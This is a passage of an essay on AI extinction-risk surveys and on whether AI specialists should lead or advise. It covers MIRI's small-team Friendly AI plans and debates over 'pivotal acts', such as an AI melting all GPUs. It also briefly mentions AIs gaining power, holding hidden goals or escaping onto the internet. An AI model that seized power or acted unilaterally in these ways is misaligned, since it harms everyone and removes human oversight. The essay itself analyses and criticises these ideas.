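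### Asking thousands of researchers

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, but did not release the 2024 results until September 2026. Those results cover 1,580 people who had presented papers at large AI conferences, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Alexander reports that over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and that 72 per cent wanted AI safety research to have higher priority.

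Alexander thinks the numbers would probably be higher now. That may be right, but researchers don't always become gloomier as AI improves. In the 2023 survey, conducted after ChatGPT came out, researchers forecast that machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task 13 years sooner than they had forecast in 2022. Yet the average probability they gave to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome fell from 14 to 9 per cent.

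*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. The survey tested the effect of wording by giving each respondent one of three questions at random. All three asked for the probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

| What the question named as the cause | Respondents | Median answer | Share answering 10% or more |
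|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The second row is odd because the median, the answer of the person in the middle, was twice as high for extinction from losing control of AI as for extinction from AI advances in general. Losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. People may find a disaster more believable when the question names a cause.

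But the doubling also exaggerates the difference between the groups. Hardly anyone gave an answer between 5 and 10 per cent, so an increase from 47 to 51 per cent in the share of respondents answering 10 or more was enough to move the median from 5 to 10. The "over half" in the 2024 survey could therefore be a very small change from 2023, even though it puts the median at 10 per cent or higher.

The mean is another matter again. For the first question it was 16.2 per cent, more than three times the median. Ten imaginary respondents show how this happens:

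1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 30, 90

The researchers' estimates have a median of 5% and a mean of about 16%. Without the one estimate of 90%, the mean would drop to about 8% and the median would still be 5%. The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks. The mean gives more influence to a worried minority, which makes sense if they know something the others don't, but is a mistake if they are just careless with numbers.

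None of these figures is an estimate of extinction alone. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction. She sees some evidence that the share is low, because some respondents described other outcomes in open-ended answers.

### Who answers

Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 researchers in 2023, and 15 per cent took part. For a large survey of busy people this is a respectable rate, but it leaves a lot of room for error. On the first question, 47 per cent of those who answered gave 10 per cent or more. If all the researchers who didn't reply would have given less, the true share among everyone invited would be

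0.15 × 0.47 ≈ 7 per cent

and if all of them would have given 10 per cent or more, it would be about 92 per cent.

Neither extreme is plausible, and AI Impacts has some good reasons to think the respondents were not unusually worried. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The organisers offered payment to attract people with no special interest in the subject. About 95 per cent of those who answered any questions finished the survey, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction.

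The best check on whether campaigners skewed the survey was a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" had the same median as everyone else, 5 per cent, so campaigners did not produce the result by responding in large numbers. But this also makes the result weaker as expert testimony, because people who had at most talked about the subject a few times gave the same typical answer.

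Self-selected groups can give very different estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience gave a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent before the event, on a slightly altered version of the first question. The altered wording and the progress of AI since 2023 may explain some of the gap, but people who attend an evening on AI and extinction are likely to be worried already. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers at a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They know the arguments far better than most conference authors, but many chose their careers because they found those arguments convincing.

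Some critics object to asking for a probability at all. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how AI Impacts framed its question. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues instead asked researchers to write down the one thing about AI that worried them most. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) reports that only 3 per cent named existential risk and another 4 per cent named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at about 11 per cent, followed by misuse and misinformation. In a separate question, 87 per cent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

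This survey got usable responses from 4,260 of the almost 100,000 people invited, or about 4 per cent. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6 per cent because they count everyone who started. The survey also included researchers from other sciences who use AI as a tool.

The 3 per cent figure and the AI Impacts result can both be accurate, because a researcher can give extinction a 10 per cent chance, perhaps many decades away, and still worry more about fraud that is happening now. The open question better shows what researchers are thinking about, but only AI Impacts asked them how likely the worst outcome is.

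### The persuasion tournament

In 2022 the economist Ezra Karger and colleagues ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought specialists together with superforecasters, people who have unusually accurate records of predicting things like elections and wars. They asked about extinction separately and set a date, which avoids two of the problems with the AI Impacts question. Grace and colleagues list the median answers for extinction caused by AI by 2100, with the range in which each group's true median probably lies:

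| Group | Median | Probable range |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk specialists | 2% | 1–4% |
| AI specialists | 3% | 0.5–10% |
| General existential risk specialists | 4.75% | 2–14% |

The AI specialists' estimate is about eight times the superforecasters', but because there were so few specialists, the real gap could be much smaller or larger. The participants then spent months arguing in teams, but the two groups finished almost as far apart as they had started.

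That is surprising, since people who share their evidence in good faith usually come closer to agreeing. The most likely reason is that the two groups disagreed about something more facts about AI couldn't settle. Superforecasters normally start with how often similar things have happened, and humanity has never gone extinct. Specialists who think superintelligence would be unprecedented will see little use in that record. Both approaches are defensible, but each makes the other side's arguments seem irrelevant.

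The same study produced the most extreme example of how wording can change an answer. The researchers gave one group examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to state the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people who gave percentages. For scale, 5 per cent divided by a million is 1 in 20 million.

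Grace doubts that this format effect seriously affects her surveys. She argues that someone who meant 0.0001 per cent would be more likely to enter 0 or 1 than 5, and that respondents who have thought a lot about the subject give slightly higher answers than the rest. She also knows of only one case in which the effect has appeared. These are fair points about AI researchers, who are used to numbers. But anyone whose answer changes that much with the format cannot have had a settled probability in mind before seeing the question.

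### "Moods with decimal points"

Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* put Hubinger's figure slightly below the New York Jets' odds of reaching the playoffs, and Pinker notes that Alexander's figure is higher than Marco Rubio's chance of winning the Republican nomination in 2028. But football odds come from many seasons of results, and people who bet on a nomination lose money if they are wrong. Extinction estimates have no such record behind them, and nobody could collect on a bet that everyone will die.

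Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points". He argues that a probability should come from counting past cases or from a tested model, and that without either, a number makes a feeling look like a measurement. Carlsmith admits that his own estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood, which fits this criticism fairly well.

Defenders of these estimates agree that there are no past cases to count. They use "probability" to mean how strongly a person believes something, as shown by the choices that person would make. If Nanda gives extinction a 10 per cent chance, he should be as reluctant to run that risk as to let someone draw from a bag of ten balls, one of which kills everybody. On this view the number has a definite meaning, and other people can check a person's estimates for consistency. For example, it would be inconsistent to give extinction a 10 per cent chance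 this decade but a 5 per cent chance this century.

Grace defends the estimates on practical grounds, much as Carlsmith does, arguing that governments act on guesses about the future whether or not anyone states them. She also thinks the surveys disprove the comforting idea that nobody who works in AI is worried. She advises treating the answers as rough estimates and investigating the danger more carefully.

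All this shows that an estimate can be meaningful, which is different from showing that it is any good. People trust weather forecasters because it rains on about three in ten of the days when they give a 30 per cent chance of rain. There is no such series for extinction. Suppose one person gives a 10 per cent chance of extinction within ten years and another gives 1 per cent, and ten years later everyone is still here. The second person gave survival a higher probability, but only by a factor of

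0.99 ÷ 0.90 = 1.1

which is hardly any evidence about which of them had the better judgement. If everyone had died, there would be no one to compare them.

### Who was right about the pace of AI

Forecasters do have a track record on questions close to this one. Those in Karger's tournament also predicted how fast AI would improve, and some of those predictions can now be checked. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and the specialists 8.6 per cent, that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated how quickly AI would improve on several standard tests, the superforecasters by more.

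These results are a good reason to listen to people close to the field about how capable AI will soon be. They are weaker evidence of general forecasting skill than they seem, because the predictions were not independent. AI improved quickly on all of these tests, so anyone who leaned towards predicting fast progress would have scored well on most questions, whether that leaning came from insight or enthusiasm.

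It is harder to say what the record implies about extinction. Part of the superforecasters' low estimate may have come from expecting AI to develop slowly. Imagine a superforecaster in 2022 who gave a 20 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2100, and a 1.9 per cent chance that it would kill everyone if it arrived:

0.20 × 0.019 ≈ 0.4 per cent

If the progress since then persuaded this person to raise the first figure to 90 per cent, the total would be

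0.90 × 0.019 ≈ 1.7 per cent

That is more than four times as high, and it closes much of the gap with the AI specialists. But the second figure hasn't changed. Being wrong about how fast models would learn mathematics doesn't show that the superforecaster was wrong about what a superintelligence would do or whether people could stop it.

### Whether building AI makes someone an expert on extinction

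Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", who may know little about the non-technical forces that will shape the outcome. The University College London team behind the open-question survey is even more sceptical. It wrote in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that it valued researchers' answers as evidence of current worries in the field, not as predictions.

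Many AI researchers have not studied this danger either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many people highly skilled in machine learning have had little contact with the basic ideas of AI safety. Someone who has spent ten years teaching computers to recognise tumours may never have needed to think about instrumental convergence. AI safety specialists have thought about the danger at length, but they are also the people most likely to have entered the field because it frightened them. It is therefore difficult to find a sample of researchers that is both broad and well informed.

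Technical knowledge matters more to some parts of the problem than to others. People who train models are well placed to judge whether training leaves unintended goals behind and whether tests would reveal them, but they disagree even there. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely it was that some of the most advanced AI systems of 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Only taking actions to gain power had a median answer below an even chance, and opinion on it was divided.

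Extinction also depends on diseases, weapons and governments. The tournament's nuclear and biological specialists know more about some of these, and their median estimate of 2 per cent was closer to the AI specialists' figure than to the superforecasters'. This gives the concern some support from outside AI, though people who study catastrophes for a living may be more inclined to expect one. Hubinger's estimate covers all these subjects in one number. His judgement of what Anthropic's models may soon be able to do deserves a good deal of trust, much more than his judgement of whether anyone on a remote island would survive them.

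## The case that specialists have a special responsibility to lead

Some people think that technical knowledge like Hubinger's brings a duty with it. Their argument has four premises:

1. A misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone.
2. Few people understand the problem well enough to help.
3. Nobody else is solving it.
4. Anyone who can prevent a great harm at a tolerable cost ought to do so.

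The conclusion that specialists should lead could mean several things. Specialists might have a duty to work on the problem even if other work would be easier or better paid. They might have a duty to warn everyone else. Or they might have a right to decide, for people who never agreed to it, which risks to run and whom to stop by force. Because that right is power over other people, it needs much more justification than the two duties, which are burdens on the specialists themselves.

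### Rescue and capacity

The fourth premise is similar to a principle that the philosopher Peter Singer defended in his 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality". Singer argued that people who can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance ought to do it. For example, someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning should wade in, even though it will ruin their clothes. He was writing about famine relief, and he thought the duty did not depend on how far away the victims were or how many other people could help.

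A programmer who takes a lower salary to work on AI safety may give up a good deal, but nothing comparable to everyone's lives. However, Singer's principle applies to anyone who can help, not only specialists. A senator who could write a useful law and a rich person who could pay for research have the same duty.

Some philosophers assign duties to the people most able to carry them out. In his 2001 essay "Distributing Responsibilities", David Miller gives the example of a swimmer in trouble off a beach, whom the strongest swimmer present should normally try to rescue. But Miller doesn't think capacity is enough, because how the trouble arose also matters. Researchers at a frontier company are helping to build the technology they fear, so they would have some duty to make it safe even if people elsewhere were better at the work.

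Duties based on capacity also depend on what people can do. If no one can align a superintelligence with present methods, as MIRI believes, no one has a duty to align one. Specialists might still have a duty to look for better methods if they have a reasonable chance of finding them. A duty to warn is easier to establish because warning requires only knowledge and an audience.

Neither Singer's principle nor Miller's example gives much support to the claim that specialists have a right to decide. The rescuer at the pond makes the sacrifice personally. Most people would also let a rescuer take someone's boat without asking, but they would be less willing to agree if the rescuer planned to sink all the other boats, might be mistaken about who was drowning, and had time to ask.

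### How few people understand the problem

The argument was more persuasive when the field was tiny. *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, which invited volunteers to visit MIRI (then called the Singularity Institute) from the summer of 2009, said that the number of people trying to avert human extinction was "frighteningly small" and that one more could plausibly "tip the balance". An eleventh person adds 10 per cent to the effort of ten, while one more person added to the roughly 750 technical specialists of late 2026 adds about 0.13 per cent. Joining them may still be well worth doing, but each person has less reason to feel indispensable.

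It is also unclear who counts as understanding the problem. Collier describes a thriving field whose members mostly expect very capable AI soon but disagree with MIRI on important points, including the sudden leap. Hundreds of people know the arguments well, but they disagree about what to do. Very few people agree with MIRI, and if only they count as understanding the problem, the premise assumes that MIRI is right.

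The premise that nobody else is solving the problem is ambiguous too. It could mean that nobody has a solution or that nobody else is likely to contribute. MIRI says that the pace of AI caught governments and voters "flat-footed". By late 2026 many of them were at least paying attention, and the field had far more money, but nobody had a solution. The lack of a solution is a good reason for capable people to join the work. It would justify leaving the work to a small group only if no one else was likely to contribute.

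### Heroic responsibility

Yudkowsky has a more demanding idea of duty, which he calls heroic responsibility. He introduced it in his fan fiction novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. In the novel, Harry believes that someone who reports a danger to a teacher is still responsible for what happens next, even if they followed the rules and someone else is in charge.

Giving specialists a special responsibility to lead makes some sense, because people often assume that someone else will act. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard over an intercom what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening. AI safety could fail in the same way if companies and governments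 each expected the other to deal with the danger.

But heroic responsibility has no obvious limit. People who feel responsible for every outcome may come to see other people's right to refuse as one more obstacle. Yudkowsky warned of this danger in a 2008 essay, "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)", which argued that evolution has made people good at sincerely believing they should take power for everyone's benefit. He thought they should therefore distrust their own arguments for doing so. His warning fits poorly with some of the plans he and his colleagues discussed.

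### A small team builds it first

According to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the Singularity Institute's goal in 2000, before it turned to safety, was to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because its founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. In *The Plan to Singularity*, an early strategy document, Yudkowsky expected "a private research team" to design a "seed AI", a program that could go on to improve itself. He later decided that the assumption about morality was completely wrong, but he kept the idea of a small team and gave it the harder job of designing an AI with benevolent goals. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) set out how someone might do this.

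Yudkowsky (2008) set out the case for a small team in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A strategy that needs everyone fails as soon as one person refuses. A strategy that needs most people, such as a law that most AI researchers obey, can take decades of political work. A "local" strategy needs only one group with enough talent and money. He thought raising $100 million would be vastly easier than changing world politics.

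A local strategy could work if the first superintelligence became so powerful that it determined everything afterwards. A small team would then have to get alignment right only once, but before anyone else built an AI to a lower standard. Yudkowsky admitted that this was an extremely difficult technical challenge. He also said that if AI did not make a sudden leap in power, it should be possible to switch to making most AIs friendly. The case for one small team is therefore much weaker if several companies improve their systems side by side, as they were doing in 2026.

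Yudkowsky also considered what would entitle a few programmers to decide everyone's future. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a Friendly AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, and act on that rather than simply adopt its programmers' values. He hoped this would keep the programmers from hijacking humanity's future and give other people less reason to fight over the AI. It was a serious attempt to limit the programmers' power, but they would still choose how to work out what humanity wanted, decide when the answer was good enough, and switch the machine on.

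Yudkowsky summed up the institute's reasoning in a video from 2011 or earlier: "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." A commenter quotes the video in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a LessWrong discussion from December 2025.

*Building toward a Friendly AI team*, a plan from mid-2012, says the institute wanted people with the mathematical ability of an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist. They would also have to be altruistic, unusually rational, trustworthy enough to keep dangerous designs secret, and committed enough to turn down a hedge fund job. According to the plan, the number of such people on Earth "may be very close to 0", so the institute would have to train some. The plan also notes that hosting the team might turn out to be the wrong strategy. One reader noticed that the team seemed to include only one person who specialised in philosophy, and asked who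 would catch that person's mistakes.

Amodei's October 2013 discussion with Yudkowsky and others was partly an argument about this plan. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky says civilization does not seem to be handling the problem and he doesn't expect this to change, "so our mission: just go do it". He adds that the work needn't happen in "MIRI's basement", but any project attempting it would have to put safety first from the start.

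Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. He also thought that with enough technical research, developers could add safety later in the process. Amodei, who went on to run a company whose models consist almost entirely of parts that no one can see inside, was sceptical that such parts alone would make an AI dangerous.

### Karnofsky's criticism

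The best-known early criticism of the small-team plan came from Holden Karnofsky, who at the time helped run GiveWell, a group that recommends charities to donors. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, posted on LessWrong in May 2012, he explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute (Karnofsky, 2012). He took the risk of extinction seriously as a cause, but he thought the institute's approach, if it had any effect, would make disaster more likely.

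He asked readers to suppose that the institute had built what it believed was a Friendly AI, and that a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked its proof of safety. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90 per cent if the institute then switched the AI on. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when people can't test them and learn from the results, and that this plan would risk the world on an untested theory.

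Karnofsky thought "tools" were safer than "agents". Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and shows the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. He argued that a very intelligent AI could work in the same way, calculating which action would be best and then explaining the calculation to a person. Researchers could use such a tool to study how to make an agent safe. He complained that the Singularity Institute had assumed any advanced AI would be an agent.

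Karnofsky also doubted that the institute's staff were the right people. They seemed to consider themselves unusually rational, but he saw few achievements to support this. In 2009 the institute lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of its $541,080 budget that year. He was also not persuaded that it deserved support as the only group working on the problem, because a donor could set the money aside until a better group came along.

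That last point bears on the argument from capacity. The only person on the beach when someone is drowning may be a poor swimmer, and if attempting a rescue would probably make things worse, their duty may be to fetch help.

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, conceded much of the criticism of its management. In the comments, collected as *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he recalled that when he took over, he phoned the institute's advisers, and most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He listed recent improvements and promised more. Yudkowsky rejected the idea that tools would be much easier to make safe, arguing that getting the mathematics right for a tool is nearly as hard as for an agent. He and Muehlhauser also replied that comparing approaches like these was part of a Friendly AI researcher's work.

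A systems administrator made the more practical objection that when a program reliably answers a question, administrators soon let it act on the answer, because approving every step is tedious. The AI industry has since done the same by turning chatbots into agents. Karnofsky was right that useful AI could begin as a tool, but wrong if he expected customers to keep it one. His objection to an untested launch has held up better, and MIRI now makes a similar point when it says that humanity gets only one critical try.

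Karnofsky later came to think that AI deserved far more attention. Open Philanthropy, which he helped to lead, gave MIRI several million dollars.

### Pivotal acts

One safe AI would not protect anyone from another company's unsafe one. MIRI's researchers therefore discussed a "pivotal act", a single use of powerful AI that would stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky's example in *AGI Ruin* is an AI that melts all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He says he isn't recommending this and gives it only to show how drastic a pivotal act would have to be.

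A commenter in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* thinks that MIRI changed its aim around 2016, from an AI that would look after the whole future to a limited one that would make the world stable enough for people to finish the job. Another remembers suggesting that MIRI use AI to earn billions of dollars, and being told that the stabilising act had to be "much bigger than that". A third, who spent years around MIRI's researchers, says they did not plan to take over the world themselves but wanted to work out what any leading company should do. If the act involved melting people's chips, it would make little difference to those people which organisation did it.

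In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that merely planning a pivotal act would make the world more dangerous. He agreed that an unaligned AI could cause extinction, and that one safe project would not be enough if the world let unsafe ones continue. But he did not think the safe project should therefore attack the others, whether by hacking, threats or tiny robots that destroy chips.

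Critch expected a company with this plan to hire people willing to be hostile to the rest of the world. These employees would find it hard to cooperate with outsiders and would grow to distrust one another. Some would leave and tell others about the plan. Rival companies would fear for their property and even their safety, and race harder to avoid becoming its victims. Once the company had a powerful AI, its staff would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them. Most of this harm could happen even if the company never carried out its plan.

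There is also the chance that someone acts by mistake. Suppose ten careful companies each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that their AI is safe and that the time has come. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the member who acts is likely to be the one who most overestimates the benefits.

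Critch thought humanity should be able to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, for example if a system escaped onto the internet, but that AI companies should not be the ones planning it. A company close to such powerful AI would probably already have other startling abilities. It could demonstrate them to influential people with no stake in the company, who could then help regulate the technology. His June 2022 *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* develops this idea and proposes many acts by many institutions instead of a single decisive one.

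A reader of the first essay replied that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." People who favoured pivotal acts mostly agreed that they were dangerous, but saw no way to make the United Nations care. A commenter on Critch's follow-up suggested that Yudkowsky might believe any strategy that could work would include something most politicians considered unthinkable. If so, the disagreement was largely about whether governments could be persuaded, and MIRI would soon change its mind about that.

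### MIRI turns to the public

By the end of 2020 MIRI had given up on its main research programme, which Soares said had "largely failed". Until 2023 it still had more hope of a technical way to stop dangerous AI from spreading than of a treaty. Then GPT-4 turned out better than some MIRI staff expected, so they thought there might be less time left. The public and politicians also took the danger more seriously than staff had predicted. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened a Senate forum that year by asking everyone for their probability of doom.

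According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the organization had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and had become relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to hold back frontier AI for a very long time. It shifted its priority to policy and public communication, while continuing some research. MIRI considered this plan very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than any other it knew of.

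The change fits the argument from capacity fairly well. Yudkowsky and Soares had come to believe that people should not attempt alignment until they have found ways to make humans smarter. If they are right, no specialist alive has the capacity to solve alignment, but specialists can still warn everyone else about the danger.

MIRI's objective in its *2024 Communications Strategy* is to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It also asks governments and companies to prepare an off-switch, the legal and technical means to halt development if they later decide to. MIRI chose to speak bluntly because it thought many organisations agreed with it in private but softened the message in public, and that a softened message would not produce strong enough laws.

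This leaves the decision with governments, although MIRI has no doubt about what they should decide. MIRI doesn't expect to convince most AI experts and doesn't think it has to. This weakens its position, because governments that accepted its warning would often be acting against the advice of other specialists.

Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, disagreed with the change. She argued that MIRI was better at research than at campaigning, and that evidence aimed at regulators, scientific advisers and AI companies would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. A reader of the announcement thought MIRI had given up too early, since perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment. Another worried that visible progress on alignment, real or not, would destroy MIRI's credibility. Someone replied that MIRI was right to say what it believed,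 and that people should trust it less if it turned out to be wrong.

### The scientists of 1945

Atomic scientists faced a similar choice between warning about a danger and deciding what to do about it. In June 1945 seven of them at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, led by James Franck, wrote a report for the US secretary of war, Henry Stimson. They opposed dropping the atomic bomb on Japan without warning, which they thought would start an arms race and make international control much harder. They suggested demonstrating it first in a desert or on a barren island.

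The Franck Report's reasoning is close to the four premises. Its signatories wrote that they "do not presume to speak authoritatively on problems of national and international policy", but that events had made them "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" unknown to the rest of humanity. They therefore felt a duty to urge the government to act, though they claimed no right to make the decision.

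Four other physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, were official government advisers. Within days they reported that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to military use. They too said that scientists had "no claim to special competence in solving the political, social, and military problems" the bomb would create. The two groups gave opposite advice, although they agreed about the physics and about who should decide.

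Leo Szilard, who had signed the Franck Report, then organised a petition to President Truman. The final version, dated 17 July and with 70 signatures, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the detailed terms. Szilard sent it through official channels, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, held on to it until 1 August. There is no good evidence that Truman saw it before the attack on Hiroshima five days later.

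A scientist who decided that warning was not enough and sabotaged the bomb would have been judging Japan's intentions and the likely toll of an invasion with very little information about either. Not all of Szilard's colleagues shared his view. In a July poll of 150 scientists at the laboratory, 46 per cent favoured a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, and 15 per cent favoured whatever use would be most effective militarily.

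Warnings about a dangerous technology can also speed up its development. In 1939 Szilard helped write Albert Einstein's letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the letter helped start the American bomb project. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* discusses a similar complaint about Yudkowsky, who introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, an early investor in the company.

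The atomic scientists had more influence after the war, when they could speak in public. Many of them campaigned against leaving atomic energy under military control, and in 1946 Congress gave control to a civilian commission. AI researchers are already mostly free to speak in public, though agreements like the one Kokotajlo refused to sign can restrict what they say about a former employer.

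## The case that specialists should advise and the public should decide

The atomic scientists of 1945 warned their government about the bomb without claiming a right to decide how to use it. Many people think AI specialists should likewise tell everyone what AI systems can do and how they might get out of control, but let elected governments and the regulators they appoint decide which risks to run. Even MIRI, which wants a halt, leaves that decision to governments.

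### A say for those who bear the risk

Medieval lawyers adopted a maxim from Roman law that everyone must approve what affects everyone. Similarly, a surgeon may know far better than a patient whether an operation will work, but still needs the patient's consent because the patient is the one who may die. If a superintelligence might kill everyone, then everyone is in the patient's position, and hardly anyone has consented.

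Consent would matter even if nobody disputed the facts. Suppose every specialist agreed that waiting a year before building a superintelligence would lower the chance of extinction by 0.3 percentage points, and that the machine would have prevented 30 million deaths from disease in that year. On average, waiting would save

8.3 billion × 0.003 ≈ 25 million lives

and cost 30 million. Someone who counted only people alive today would go ahead. Someone who also cared whether humanity had a future would wait, and a person with terminal cancer might answer differently from a healthy parent of small children. Knowing how to train a neural network doesn't help with that choice.

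The same principle applies to people who want to stop AI, since a halt would also affect patients who never agreed to it. Governments only partly satisfy the principle. The US Congress, whose laws bind most frontier AI companies, represents about 340 million people, or 4 per cent of the world's population.

Pope Leo XIV addressed this gap on 30 October 2026, at a Vatican meeting of AI researchers. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, co-sponsored the event. Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, argued that the ethical principles are mostly known, but that the world lacks institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice. He wanted people to be able to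 examine decisions about AI, challenge them and obtain a remedy for harm. He also opposed giving AI systems legal personhood, because victims might then face "a faceless entity" with no human to hold responsible. Marcus, who attended, endorsed all of it and printed the English text in *Report from the Vatican* (2026).

The Pope mostly discussed how people use AI, and he didn't say the new institutions should answer to voters. International bodies are often further from voters than national governments. But he asked for "effective, informed and responsible human oversight" of decisions about life, freedom and force, and oversight can't be informed without specialists.

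### What technical skill covers

Deciding whether to halt AI development requires judging whether China would keep an agreement, how inspectors would find a hidden data centre, and what to do about a country caught cheating. Researchers don't learn to judge these things by training language models. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) quotes Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at the Oxford Internet Institute. She thought a slowdown possible "in theory" but called the international cooperation it needs "highly unrealistic". She may be wrong, but expertise in neural networks doesn't make someone better able to judge whether she is.

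Jenna Burrell, a researcher affiliated with the institute Data & Society, has a computer science degree. In Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, she says it is very dangerous for democracy to let the people who build a technology make all the decisions about it. They can always say that the subject is too hard for outsiders, who must therefore trust them. She adds that engineers are probably worse than ordinary people at working out what users need. That is plausible for a program that decides who gets welfare payments, because claimants know things about their lives that the programmer doesn't, but it is much less plausible that engineers are worse at judging whether training has left a model with a hidden goal.

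The competence objection shows that AI specialists are one group of advisers among several, and that somebody has to weigh their advice against the rest. It doesn't show that the public would choose well, because voters also know less about diplomacy than diplomats do. The argument for having elected officials weigh the advice is that voters can remove them.

### Who pays the specialists

Safety researchers at frontier companies judge their employers' products, and those with much of their savings in company shares stand to lose money by concluding that the company should stop. Coxon accepted that loss, but oversight can't depend on everyone doing so. Specialists at nonprofits have the opposite problem, because their donors give to reduce a danger and might give less if it turned out to be small. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

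In September 2026 Amodei proposed that the leading companies agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of AI, with an exemption from the antitrust laws that stop competitors from colluding. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, replied that the rules for such an important technology can't come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Gomez has a commercial interest too, since Cohere would have to follow standards written by its larger rivals, but the merit of his objection doesn't depend on that interest.

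Amodei also offered outside evaluators free access to Anthropic's offices. Elham Tabassi, who directs AI policy work at the Brookings Institution, told Huamani and Chan that until companies settle and publish the details, this remains a "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" arrangement. The company can still end the evaluators' access or limit what they see.

Financial auditing had a similar weakness. Companies choose and pay the accountants who check their books, and in 2001 the energy company Enron collapsed after its auditor approved misleading accounts. Congress responded by creating a public board that sets auditing standards and inspects the auditors. Companies still pay for their audits but no longer control the terms. AI evaluators could work under a similar arrangement, and most would still be specialists.

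### A close-knit field

Even specialists with no money at stake may share the same blind spots. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied how the AI safety community forms and sustains itself by looking at four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups, drawn together by effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk, had become a single "epistemic community", meaning people who share both a set of values and a way of deciding what is true.

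In their account, each activity leads people to the others. A student joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes career advice from people there, gets a job at an AI company and reads safety papers on the same forums in the evening. Members then spread through companies, universities and policy groups, where they influence how outsiders think about AI.

Shazeda Ahmed began the project in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving the field large sums. She told Hendrix that some computer science professors took grants from his fund to get out of a term's teaching, without asking what the money was meant to promote. She also said forum users sometimes advised each other not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. Tobacco-funded researchers, by contrast, have to disclose who paid them.

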